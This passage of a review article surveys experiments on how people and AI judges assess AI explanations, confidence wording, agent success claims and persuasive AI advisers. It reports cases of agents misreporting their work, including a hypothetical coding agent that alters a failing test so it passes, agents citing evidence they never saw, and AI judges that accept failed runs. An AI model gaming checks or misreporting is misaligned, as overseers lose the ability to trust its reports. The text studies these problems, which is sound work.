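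The benefit of matched wording depends on how informative the model's confidence is, which varies a great deal between models and tasks. If a model is equally confident about its right and wrong answers, matched wording would not help people tell them apart. Matched wording also helps less if the ordinary explanations already make doubtful answers look doubtful, as a newer model's might.

### A test in which calibrated wording did not help

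Zhu and colleagues tried a similar idea without success. They ranked answers by confidence and had a model rewrite the justifications of the least confident k% to sound uncertain, while keeping the information and the conclusion. They varied k from 0 to 100, using three models' answers to mathematics and general exam questions. They measured confidence in three ways: the average log-probability of the words in the response, the number the model output when asked for its confidence, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

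If the model's confidence identifies its errors, balanced verifiability (v_bal) should be highest at an intermediate k, where only the doubtful answers sound doubtful. Instead, the best k was usually 0 or 100, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. Making every answer sound uncertain worked at least as well as making only the doubtful ones sound uncertain.

The two studies used different measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose uncertain wording makes raters 10 percentage points less likely to accept a verdict. If the AI sounds uncertain about everything, raters' accuracy falls by 10 points on correct verdicts and rises by 10 points on wrong ones, so v_bal stays the same.

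Now suppose the AI sounds uncertain about 20% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. The raters do 2 percentage points worse on correct verdicts and 4 points better on wrong ones, which raises v_bal by only 0.01. Useful wording could therefore produce an improvement as small as those Zhu and colleagues found.

Such a small improvement would also be hard to detect. With 200 questions split evenly among the four groups that v_bal averages, the standard error of one rater's v_bal is about 0.03. Comparing the same questions at different values of k removes some of that noise, but which k comes out best could still be partly luck.

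AUC, by contrast, can improve even if nobody switches from accepting to rejecting. Making every answer sound equally uncertain would not improve it if all the probabilities fell together and kept their order. The strategy that worked best for Zhu and colleagues would therefore have shown no benefit in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

The raters also differed. Zhu and colleagues used three AI models, which had to answer yes or no. Most people in the other study knew too little to check an exam answer and had little to judge by except the text. An AI rater that can follow a calculation may rely less on tone. The 19 students who checked the AI raters' reliability never judged justifications rewritten to sound uncertain, so no human evidence supports the negative result.

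Another explanation from Zhu and colleagues is that models often fail to detect their own errors. Their data only partly support this. In a separate test, they took five answers to each competition mathematics problem and kept the one the model rated most likely to be correct, which raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points compared with choosing at random. The model's confidence was therefore somewhat informative, at least for comparing answers to the same problem. It may be less informative about which problems the model tends to get wrong, which is what one needs to know to decide which answers should sound uncertain.

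Another possible explanation is that the way Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions made the models' confidence look unusually informative. This is less likely because GPT-3.5's internal probabilities had a slightly higher AUC on the full set of exam questions (0.78) than on the selected ones (0.75).

The experiment with human participants is the better evidence about human readers, and it shows that matched wording can improve their beliefs. Neither study tested whether matched wording improves people's decisions to accept or reject a verdict.

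### Confident wording and mistakes in the reasoning

Few people can find the mistake in an explanation of a subject they don't know, so *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used moral judgements about everyday situations, on which most people have their own views. Participants saw a picture and a short description, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the label in an existing dataset, which reflects majority opinion.

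GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. Some versions were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. GPT-4 then added words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" without changing the content. The researchers aimed to recruit 800 people, each of whom judged one case.

| Verdict | Wording | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
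|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
| Correct | Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Correct | Hedged | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
| Incorrect | Neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Incorrect | Confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Incorrect | Hedged | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

With confident wording, the share of people who reported an error was 7 points lower when the verdict was correct and 10 points lower when it was incorrect. Hedged wording made almost no difference. Agreement and trust were both very slightly lower with confident wording. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that a confident tone increases reliance.

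The drop in reported errors is also uncertain. If 800 people were split evenly among the six rows, with about 133 in each, the margin of error on each drop is about 12 points. The two drops average about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than it appears. Park and colleagues do not report a significance test for it.

The percentages in the table also seem to include people who saw sound reasoning, since they match the study's overall averages only if those people are counted. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. Among people who saw sound reasoning, 4% reported an error when it led to a correct verdict and 27% when it led to an incorrect one. But the researchers found lower detection for all three kinds of planted mistake, most clearly for missing steps, so fewer false alarms are unlikely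 to explain the whole drop.

Missing steps were the hardest mistakes to notice even without a confident tone. When the verdict was correct, 31% of people noticed a missing step, compared with 55% for contradictions and 51% for invented details.

Agreement probably stayed the same because people could judge the situation for themselves. Average agreement was about 5 for correct verdicts and 2.5 for incorrect ones, whatever the wording. In the exam experiment, where participants knew little about the subject, the wording strongly affected belief. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that stated confidence matters most to people with no opinion of their own.

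### When people resist a confident verdict

Stated confidence can also seem to backfire, as it did with Loconte and colleagues' fictitious lie detector. The detector gave its verdicts on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with more extreme positions for more confident verdicts. Participants answered on an identical slider that started at zero. On average, their answers were 19 points closer to the "truth" end than the detector's when it classified an account as a lie, and 5 points closer to the "lie" end when it classified an account as true.

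People's answers were further from the detector's when it was more confident, but a larger distance doesn't always mean they believed it less. Suppose the detector's verdict moves from −15 to −45 and a participant's answer moves from −5 to −20. The distance grows from 10 to 25 points, even though the participant has become more convinced that the account is a lie.

The detector's verdicts were on average about 25 points from the centre in either direction, so participants' answers must have averaged about −5 when it said "lie" and +19 when it said "truth". Their average answer leaned the same way as the detector in both cases, but only slightly when it said "lie".

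These two positions are each 12 points from +7. People who start at +7, a mild belief that an account is true, and move equally far whichever way the detector points would produce this pattern. Their resistance to accusations could then come entirely from their starting point, with no special distrust of the AI. The experiment had no group that judged the accounts without a detector, so it can't confirm this explanation.

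As the AI's stated confidence rose, the distance between people's judgments and the AI's, regardless of direction, grew for "lie" verdicts but stayed about the same for "truth" verdicts. People therefore kept up with the AI's rising confidence only when it said "truth". This suggests that the effect of confidence was probably not just a by-product of people staying near the middle of the slider, which would have affected both kinds of verdict alike.

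In the main analysis, the effect of confidence depended on both the detector's accuracy and its verdict. This part of the result is fragile, because the three-way interaction disappeared when the researchers added back the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

The paper's title says that people "incorrectly" reject these judgements, which is fair for only one of the two detectors. People who saw the 89%-accurate detector had an AUC of 0.76, while the detector alone had 0.90, so they would have done better by copying it. People who saw the 54%-accurate detector had an AUC of 0.57, while the detector had 0.54, so they did no worse by departing from it. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its judgements, with a correlation of 0.34.

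Even with the better detector, rejecting an accusation could be reasonable if false accusations are bad enough. Half of the accounts were lies, so the detector's accusations were right about 89% of the time. By the threshold formula given earlier, a person should reject such an accusation only if wrongly calling someone a liar is more than eight times as bad as wrongly believing a lie. The experiment didn't reward accuracy, and the people accused faced no consequences, so we can't tell from participants' answers how they weighed the two mistakes.

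More confident verdicts were also no more likely to be right, because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random. The detector was correct 89% of the time (or 54%) at every level, so participants who gave no extra weight to a very confident accusation were not ignoring useful evidence.

### Whether it is a mistake to believe a confident AI

Most of these experiments are harder to interpret because they assign the confidence wording at random. In everyday life, people who say they are sure are probably right more often than people who say they aren't, and the confidence heuristic relies on this. A reader who has learned to trust confident answers more will look gullible in an experiment where answers with "I am sure" are wrong as often as answers with "I am not sure".

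Ben, for example, gave the AI's confident verdicts a 76% chance of being correct and the others 54%, and both estimates were exactly right. Suppose a researcher assigns confident wording to a random half of the verdicts, so that 70% are correct with either wording. Ben's estimates are then 6 points too high for the confidently worded verdicts and 16 points too low for the rest, for an average calibration error of 11 points. The researcher would also find that the wording changed Ben's belief by 22 points, and might call this a bias.

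This defence works only if the wording of real AI systems helps people tell whether an answer is correct. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models wrote the ordinary explanations without instructions about tone. If tone were a reliable guide, people strongly influenced by it should have been good at judging these answers, but they did only slightly better than chance.

Models also seem to sound certain much more often than they sound doubtful. Park and colleagues examined six older models that interpret images and found words of certainty in 23–36% of outputs and hedges in only 4–9%. The habit of believing confident speakers may therefore come mainly from dealing with other people, and may work less well with AI. But rare hedges could still be informative, so it could be sensible to doubt an answer that begins "I am not sure" even if "I am sure" means very little.

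In the matched judgements, wording was related to correctness, so they allow a rough test of whether people give wording the right weight. Calibration errors of 11 to 23 points remained. Most of the error came from believing the answers too much on the exam questions and too little on the trivia questions. This could happen if people take "I am sure" to mean about the same thing from any model on any subject. That would be a reasonable starting assumption, but it would lead to mistakes until people learned how accurate a particular AI was.

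A longer explanation may also be a sign of knowledge in ordinary life, because people who know a subject well can often say more about it. In the experiment, length was a poor guide to whether these models' answers were right. Participants had no obvious way to discover this, because the procedure gave them no feedback on accuracy.

Even if the habit is sensible, randomizing the wording is useful because a developer can make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. The experiment shows that readers would then believe more wrong answers. They would have no reason to suspect a change until they discovered some of the errors.

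A researcher could test the objection by telling half of the participants that the wording is random. Anyone who treats confidence as evidence should then ignore the wording. If the informed half still believed "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", and by as much as the other half did, the usefulness of confidence in everyday life would no longer justify their response.

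## Studies of justifications that cite an observed change or other evidence

When a shopping agent writes "The order page now shows a confirmation number", the customer can open the page to check, whereas "I am certain the order went through" gives them nothing specific to look for.

Like stated confidence, the claim about the page can be useful evidence even to a customer who doesn't check it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 orders go through, and the agent mentions a confirmation number for 630 of them and for 90 of the 300 that fail. An order reported with a number then has an 88% chance of having gone through, compared with 25% for an order reported without one, so it may be reasonable to believe the claim without checking.

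Suppose the page shows no number in 30 of those 90 failures. Customers who open the page catch all 30, and 91% of the orders they still believe went through did so. The other 60 pages show a number, but it might belong to an order for the wrong item or one the customer placed last week. Checking the claim is easier than checking the verdict, but it catches fewer errors.

### How a state-change claim can mislead

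The reported change may not have happened (a *missing change*). It may have happened but not be the change the task required (a *wrong change*). Or something other than the agent's work may have caused it (a *wrong cause*).

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice when they double-click the Pay button. An automated test that imitates a double click has been failing. A coding agent edits the program and reports, "The bug is fixed. The double-payment test was failing and now passes."

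| | What really happened | If the developer runs the test once | How to find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing change | The agent never ran the test, which still fails | It fails | Run the test |
| Wrong change | The agent altered the test so that it no longer counts the charges | It passes | Read the edit, or double-click Pay in a trial copy of the shop |
| Wrong cause | The edit did nothing; the test fails only half the time and happened to pass | It passes half the time | Run the test many times, with and without the edit |

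The bug remains in all three cases, but a single run of the test reliably exposes only the missing change.

The number of passing runs needed to rule out luck depends on how often the test failed before the edit. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the edit worked, and the test would fail half the time if it hadn't. One pass raises that chance to 67%, and five passes in a row raise it to 97%. If the test had failed only one time in a hundred before the edit, five passes would raise the chance to 51%.

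A verdict can be correct even if the cause given for it is wrong. If a colleague repaired the payment system while the agent was working, the agent would be right to say "the bug is fixed" but wrong to say "my edit fixed the bug." Researchers have to decide which of these claims is the verdict before they label it.

Real agents produce such cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a missing change in a food order. The user believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows a wrong change in a spreadsheet, where an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell although the task called for the two words in adjacent cells. The forged success message in the product-return task described earlier is a case of a wrong cause, because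 the researchers produced the message and the shop had not registered a return.

### Claims without evidence behind them

An agent can also describe something it never saw. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the page it had reached was a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen.

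Nam and colleagues tested agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people had written down the evidence an agent would need to see to justify an answer. An AI judge decided whether the answer seemed to complete the task, whether the required evidence had appeared on the agent's screen, and whether that evidence supported the answer's main claims. The table combines the published results for the two languages.

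| Agent | Answer looked successful | Evidence seen and claims supported | Evidence seen, but claims went further | Required evidence not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83.2% | 48.6% | 21.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 31.8% | 15.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 35.0% | 14.5% | 11.4% |

The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding. For Claude, more than half of the answers that looked successful lacked full support, and nearly two-fifths came without the required evidence.

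The first column depends only on the request and the final answer, so it is roughly the share of answers that might satisfy a reader who saw nothing else, not a measure of accuracy. An unsupported answer may still be correct, because the agent may have learned the fact in training, although training is a poor source for today's prices or opening hours. The benchmark also marks down answers that combine what the agent saw with common sense.

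The AI judge's labels seem fairly reliable. They matched people's labels on 91% of 126 runs. Three people also reviewed the Gemini runs that the judge had marked as lacking the required evidence, and all three agreed in 25 of 27 cases.

The middle columns matter most to a reader who checks citations. When an agent has seen the evidence but claims more than it shows, a reader who opens the cited page will find that it is relevant and supports part of the answer. The reader may then accept the unsupported claims too.

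### How often programs and AI judges get it wrong

To measure whether people wrongly accept an AI's claim that something changed, researchers first need to know which changes happened. Checking every case by hand is slow, so they often use a program or another AI model.

Wei and colleagues ran agents in 33 desktop applications and wrote programs that read each application's data directly, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell. For 120 completed runs, they compared the verdicts of these programs and of an AI judge with human labels. The judge read the agent's record and picked out the screenshots that seemed most relevant. The programs agreed with the human labels on 113 runs, while the judge agreed with them on 95, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

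Screenshots hide some important details. Two words in one spreadsheet cell look almost the same as two words in adjacent cells. In a command window, the line reporting an error may have scrolled out of view, but a program can check whether the output file exists.

However, the programs had needed repairs to do this well. In one run, an agent correctly tagged three photographs, but the program looked for the tags in the wrong database, so four of the ten checks failed. An AI model found the mistake by comparing its own verdict with the program's. In a separate set of 450 simple tasks, the AI model and the programs disagreed on 159. Wei and colleagues traced 76 of the disagreements to errors in the programs and repaired 68.

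Before such repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 runs, only 6 points more than the AI judge did. The repairs raised agreement to 94%. The comparison also favours programs because the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. The best way to make an answer key may be to use both methods and have people settle the disagreements.

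Wei and colleagues report only how often the judge agreed with people, so its 25 errors could include successful runs that it rejected. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate mistaken rejections from mistaken acceptances. They took runs that people had confirmed as successful and altered the results. Some alterations broke the task, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Others changed only irrelevant details, such as the size of a window.

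The AI verifier accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants. By signal-detection measures, it distinguished the two well (d′ ≈ 2.7) and had only a slight bias towards accepting (c ≈ −0.2). Every near miss was a wrong change, so the test doesn't show how well the verifier would detect that a change had the wrong cause.

### A tendency to approve

AI judges did much worse on failures that agents produced themselves. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked AI models that can read images to judge about 1,300 runs from web and desktop tasks. The models accepted most of the successful runs and many of the failed ones, a pattern the researchers call *agreement bias*. They measure this bias as the average of the judge's verdicts minus the average of the correct ones, which is the same as excess acceptance (E).

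They then tried a two-step method. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then reads the record of the run and judges the run against that description. The table shows three of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Method | Good runs accepted (h) | Failed runs accepted (f) | E | d′ | c |
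|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | One step | 96% | 66% | 41 points | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | Two steps | 90% | 49% | 29 points | 1.31 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One step | 94% | 45% | 27 points | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two steps | 88% | 24% | 12 points | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | One step | 86% | 22% | 8 points | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 | Two steps | 85% | 13% | 2 points | 2.16 | 0.05 |

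All three judges accepted fewer failed runs after describing a good attempt. The weakest judge improved only by becoming stricter, since its d′ didn't rise. GPT-5 became stricter and also somewhat better at telling good runs from bad ones.

The rates depend partly on a lenient answer key. When the task was to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the benchmark's program passed an agent that bought the first search result if it happened to be the right one. A judge using the two-step method rejected such a run because the agent had not checked which product was cheapest. That rejection is scored as an error, which lowers h.

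These judges saw screenshots and the agents' actions but nothing the agents had written about their work, so their excess acceptance can't be a persuasion effect. Accepting 45% of failed runs without seeing a justification is a high baseline, and researchers need to measure it before attributing wrong acceptances to justifications.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote barely helped. On the web tasks, it raised the share of failures that the judge caught from 47% to 48%. Letting the judge answer "partial success", rather than only success or failure, helped more, raising the share from 36% to 47%. On the desktop tasks, the extra option made little difference.

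The verifier in the near-miss test may have done better partly because it also began by listing the task's requirements. This is uncertain because the two experiments used different models and kinds of failure.

The material a judge reads also limits which faults it can catch. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-service desk that issues refunds, took correct runs, and added one fault to each. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. In one of these, the agent paid a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

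An AI judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the correct runs from which the faulty ones were made equally often, because the request and reply were identical in both. These rates therefore reflect only how often the judge flags certain replies, whether or not the run contains a fault.

When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it missed false statements in the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to 50 of the replies. The model flagged one of the promises every time it appeared, but flagged the other three, which appeared 42 times in total, only once.

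The judge was a small model, and the faults were artificial. But a customer sees only the reply, so a system can pass a careful check of its actions and still mislead the customer about them.

AI judges may also need written descriptions of screenshots. Nam and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 89–97% of decisions when a model had first written down what each screenshot showed, but on only 58–72% when it worked from the images directly.

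### What people miss in an agent's record

In each of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company checked an agent's work. The agent browsed websites and kept a record of its steps, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to do at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them then found the correct answer.

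Some people noticed a problem and accepted the result anyway. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it. A measure of acceptance would group this person with those who noticed nothing, although the two groups would need different kinds of help.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to annotated screenshots, and a checklist (which the researchers call a specification) of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants could always open the full record.

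| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Correct outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% |
| Answer with linked evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% |

The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with different tasks and a difference of six judgements could be due to chance. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as correct.

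When participants accepted a wrong output, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, but a flowchart can accurately show that an agent looked up reviews and compared them without showing that it misread one. Other participants cited the presence of supporting evidence, sometimes without opening all of it.

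For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with the standard display and four with the new one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half the outputs were correct. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

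| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Excess acceptance (E) | 19 points | 23 points |
| Confidence when rightly accepting | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when rightly rejecting | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, entirely because participants accepted two more correct outputs. They caught no additional errors, but they caught errors about 40 seconds faster on average.

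The change in confidence ratings was more worrying. With the standard display, participants were much less sure of the outputs they wrongly accepted than of those they rightly accepted, so someone who rechecked their least confident decisions would have found many of the mistakes. That difference disappeared with the new display.

This finding rests on 11 wrong acceptances under each display. The increase in confidence for those cases was 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), so the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

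The green ticks may be part of the explanation, as the researchers suggest. They wrote the checklist by hand to match the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. A tick works as both a claim about evidence and a statement of confidence. One participant said the display seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark. The experiment can't show which of the two raised people's confidence.

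Another possible explanation is how the participants checked. They often verified the parts that were easy to judge, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. A reader who has confirmed several true claims may feel that they have checked the verdict. The developer in the earlier example would be in the same position after running the altered test and seeing it pass.

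These participants were familiar with AI agents, had about five minutes per output and could use the web freely. Many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so false acceptance may be more common outside the laboratory.

Finding a fault is slow even when people know there is one. In a preliminary study for *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people watched recordings of three failed web tasks each and needed about 15 minutes in total to work out what had gone wrong. *ReUseIt* proposes describing in advance how a page should look before and after each important step, so that users can check a few page states instead of watching a long replay. These descriptions make a missing change easy to see, but users can spot a wrong change only if the descriptions specify the right one.

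### Confidence statements compared with sensor reports

The studies of agent records have no condition in which the agent only says how sure it is. The closest direct comparison comes from research on robots. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared explanations that a simulated robot generated automatically. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyses data from what appears to be the same experiment.

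Participants searched buildings with the robot, which entered each one first and reported whether it was safe. They then chose whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked but took time, and anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation. Each person worked with one version of the robot for three missions of eight buildings.

One robot was always right. The other was right 80% of the time, because a faulty camera made it report some buildings with armed people inside as safe. Some participants received only the verdict. For others, the robot added either its confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a report from two or three of its sensors. In one such report, the camera had not detected any gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation.

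The type of explanation affected how much people trusted the robot, how often they followed it and how often they decided correctly. With the less able robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions. Gurney and colleagues give no separate scores for confidence statements and sensor reports, so it's unclear which helped more.

One would expect sensor reports to help in this task, partly because the faulty robot's only errors were calling dangerous buildings safe. When a participant dies after hearing "78% confident", they learn only that the robot can be wrong. After a sensor report, they may work out that the camera is faulty and rely more on what the microphone picked up. This advantage depends on finding out about the errors, which participants did almost immediately. It might not appear with a single report about a refund that the customer can't check for weeks.

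The sensor reports also show how an accurate observation can support a wrong verdict. The robot with the faulty camera was correct in saying "I have not detected any armed gunmen" even if there were gunmen in the building. A participant who took the sentence as a report about the building rather than the camera would have been misled.

Gurney and colleagues describe a second experiment in which participants searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned from its mistakes. One version of the robot gave the sensor reading behind its verdict. Another also reported what it had learned, with statements such as "I've updated the parameters of my model based on this result." Participants had no direct way to check such claims about changes in the robot itself.

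People who heard both kinds of statement followed the robot more often than people who heard only the sensor reading or no explanation, and they also made more correct decisions. The increase seemed to come mainly from trusting the robot when it advised against protective gear. The robot really had updated its model, so it was reasonable for people to find the claim persuasive. They might have been just as persuaded by a robot that made the same claim without learning anything, but the experiment didn't test this.

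Gurney and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the robot depended on their own performance. In the first experiment, participants who made 10 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale, after controlling for the robot's version and how often they followed it. Chance and the participant's own choices can therefore affect a trust rating.

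None of the experiments described so far varies stated confidence independently of whether a claimed state change really happened. Steyvers and colleagues changed how sure an explanation sounded but included no claims about observed changes. In the robot experiment, confidence statements and sensor reports never appeared together, so no one saw the same observation reported with different levels of confidence. False observations also came only from the less accurate robot, which had the faulty camera. The new display for agent records combined ticks, evidence and links, and participants saw it either whole or not at all.

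These experiments therefore can't show whether the false claim "the order page now shows a confirmation number" persuades people more than "I am certain", or whether adding "I am certain" to the false claim makes people less likely to open the page.

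## Experiments in which the researcher decides when the AI is right

An AI that chooses its own answers makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people also find mistakes hardest to spot. If people accept its wrong answers nearly as often as its correct ones, the reason could be the difficulty of the questions rather than the AI's arguments. A researcher can rule this out by deciding at random, for each question, whether the AI argues for the correct answer or a wrong one. The correct and wrong answers then come from about the same mix of easy and hard questions.

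The *truth advantage* (h − f) is how much more often people accept the AI's verdict when it is correct than when it is wrong. When the truth advantage is zero, knowing that someone accepted a verdict doesn't help you judge whether it is correct. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 80% of both its correct and its wrong verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, they accept 560 correct ones and 240 wrong ones, and reject 140 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so 70% of the accepted verdicts are correct, as are 70% of the rejected ones.

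The design also shows how much a justification increases acceptance of correct verdicts and of incorrect ones. A justification that raises both h and f by 20 points is persuasive, but it does not change the truth advantage.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

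The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation as feedback. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times out of 4 | Right 0 times out of 4 |
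|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The participant's surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The participant's surest correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | One the participant was sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | One the participant was sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

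With feedback, people followed an AI with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

On the fifth question of Experiment 3, the adviser was always wrong, and participants had been right and about 95% sure of their answer. The 67% is therefore a false-acceptance rate. Learning that the adviser had been right the previous four times made participants more likely to be misled (67%, against 38% without feedback), while learning that it had been wrong all four times made them less likely to be misled (21%, against 48%).

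Following the adviser with the good record was still a reasonable policy. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few observations, adds one success and one failure to the record. After four correct answers out of four, it gives the adviser a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time. Participants were more confident than that in their own answers, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Participants lost by deferring only because the researchers had picked a question that the participants had answered correctly.

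The 61% who followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four are harder to defend. By the same rule, its chance of being right was 1 in 6, so with two options they should have chosen the other one. They also rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. But people who use AI have earlier experience with it. If someone had seen an AI answer 18 of 20 questions correctly before it made four errors in a row, its record would still be 18 out of 24, or 75%.

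Without feedback, people who are usually right about a subject might still suspect a poor adviser because it often disagrees with them. The experiments also removed this cue. The adviser disagreed with participants on two of the first four questions regardless of its accuracy, and exactly half of participants' own answers to those questions were right. People may therefore learn more about a real AI without feedback than these participants could.

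Even so, the adviser's accuracy affected people's choices at first. In Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. By the fifth question, both advisers were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

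### When correct answers have an advantage

An adviser that is always right differs from one that is always wrong in both its record and its current argument. To isolate the effect of the argument, Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations, before the adviser had a record, with the fifth conversations of Experiments 1, 2 and 4, in which they had randomly assigned the adviser to the correct or the wrong side. Across 677 disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was correct and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

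That ten-point truth advantage came almost entirely from people who were confident to begin with. The table shows the switching rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the correct answer | 83% | 77% |
| Correct, so the AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Truth advantage | 1 point | 17 points |

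People who were unsure moved about as readily towards a wrong answer as towards a correct one. In Experiment 1, the fifth conversation raised their average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

The choice of questions affects all of these figures. The researchers wrote questions that people tend to get wrong, and students who answered them alone in a preliminary test were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Many of the confident participants held a common misconception, and some of those who were right may have had only a vague reason for their answer. People probably have better reasons for their confidence on subjects they know well, and the truth advantage could be larger there.

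The choice of last question also mattered. Without feedback, the AI changed people's answers 89% of the time in Experiment 2, where the fifth question was one they were unsure about, and 44% of the time in Experiment 3, where it was the one they had answered correctly and were most sure of. That was the main difference between the two experiments, so neither number measures how persuasive the AI is in general.

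The AI also sometimes gave up its side, in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a correct one. A single puzzle about a sourdough starter accounted for nearly half of these cases. The AI gave up in 12 of the 677 conversations, and leaving those 12 out shrinks the truth advantage enough that it could be due to chance. But leaving them out may be unfair, since the AI may have given up because the participant argued well.

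### Bare hints and human advisers

In Experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message such as "The correct answer is: A". Comparing them with participants who talked to the AI gives an estimate of how much a whole conversation persuades people. On the fifth question, where the advice was always wrong, 17% of people followed the message alone and 42% followed the AI that argued for its answer. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which said the message came from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner only "an advisor".

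Conversation also made correct advice more persuasive, and the increase was larger than for incorrect advice. The table covers the first four questions, for participants who got no feedback and whose first answer differed from the AI's.

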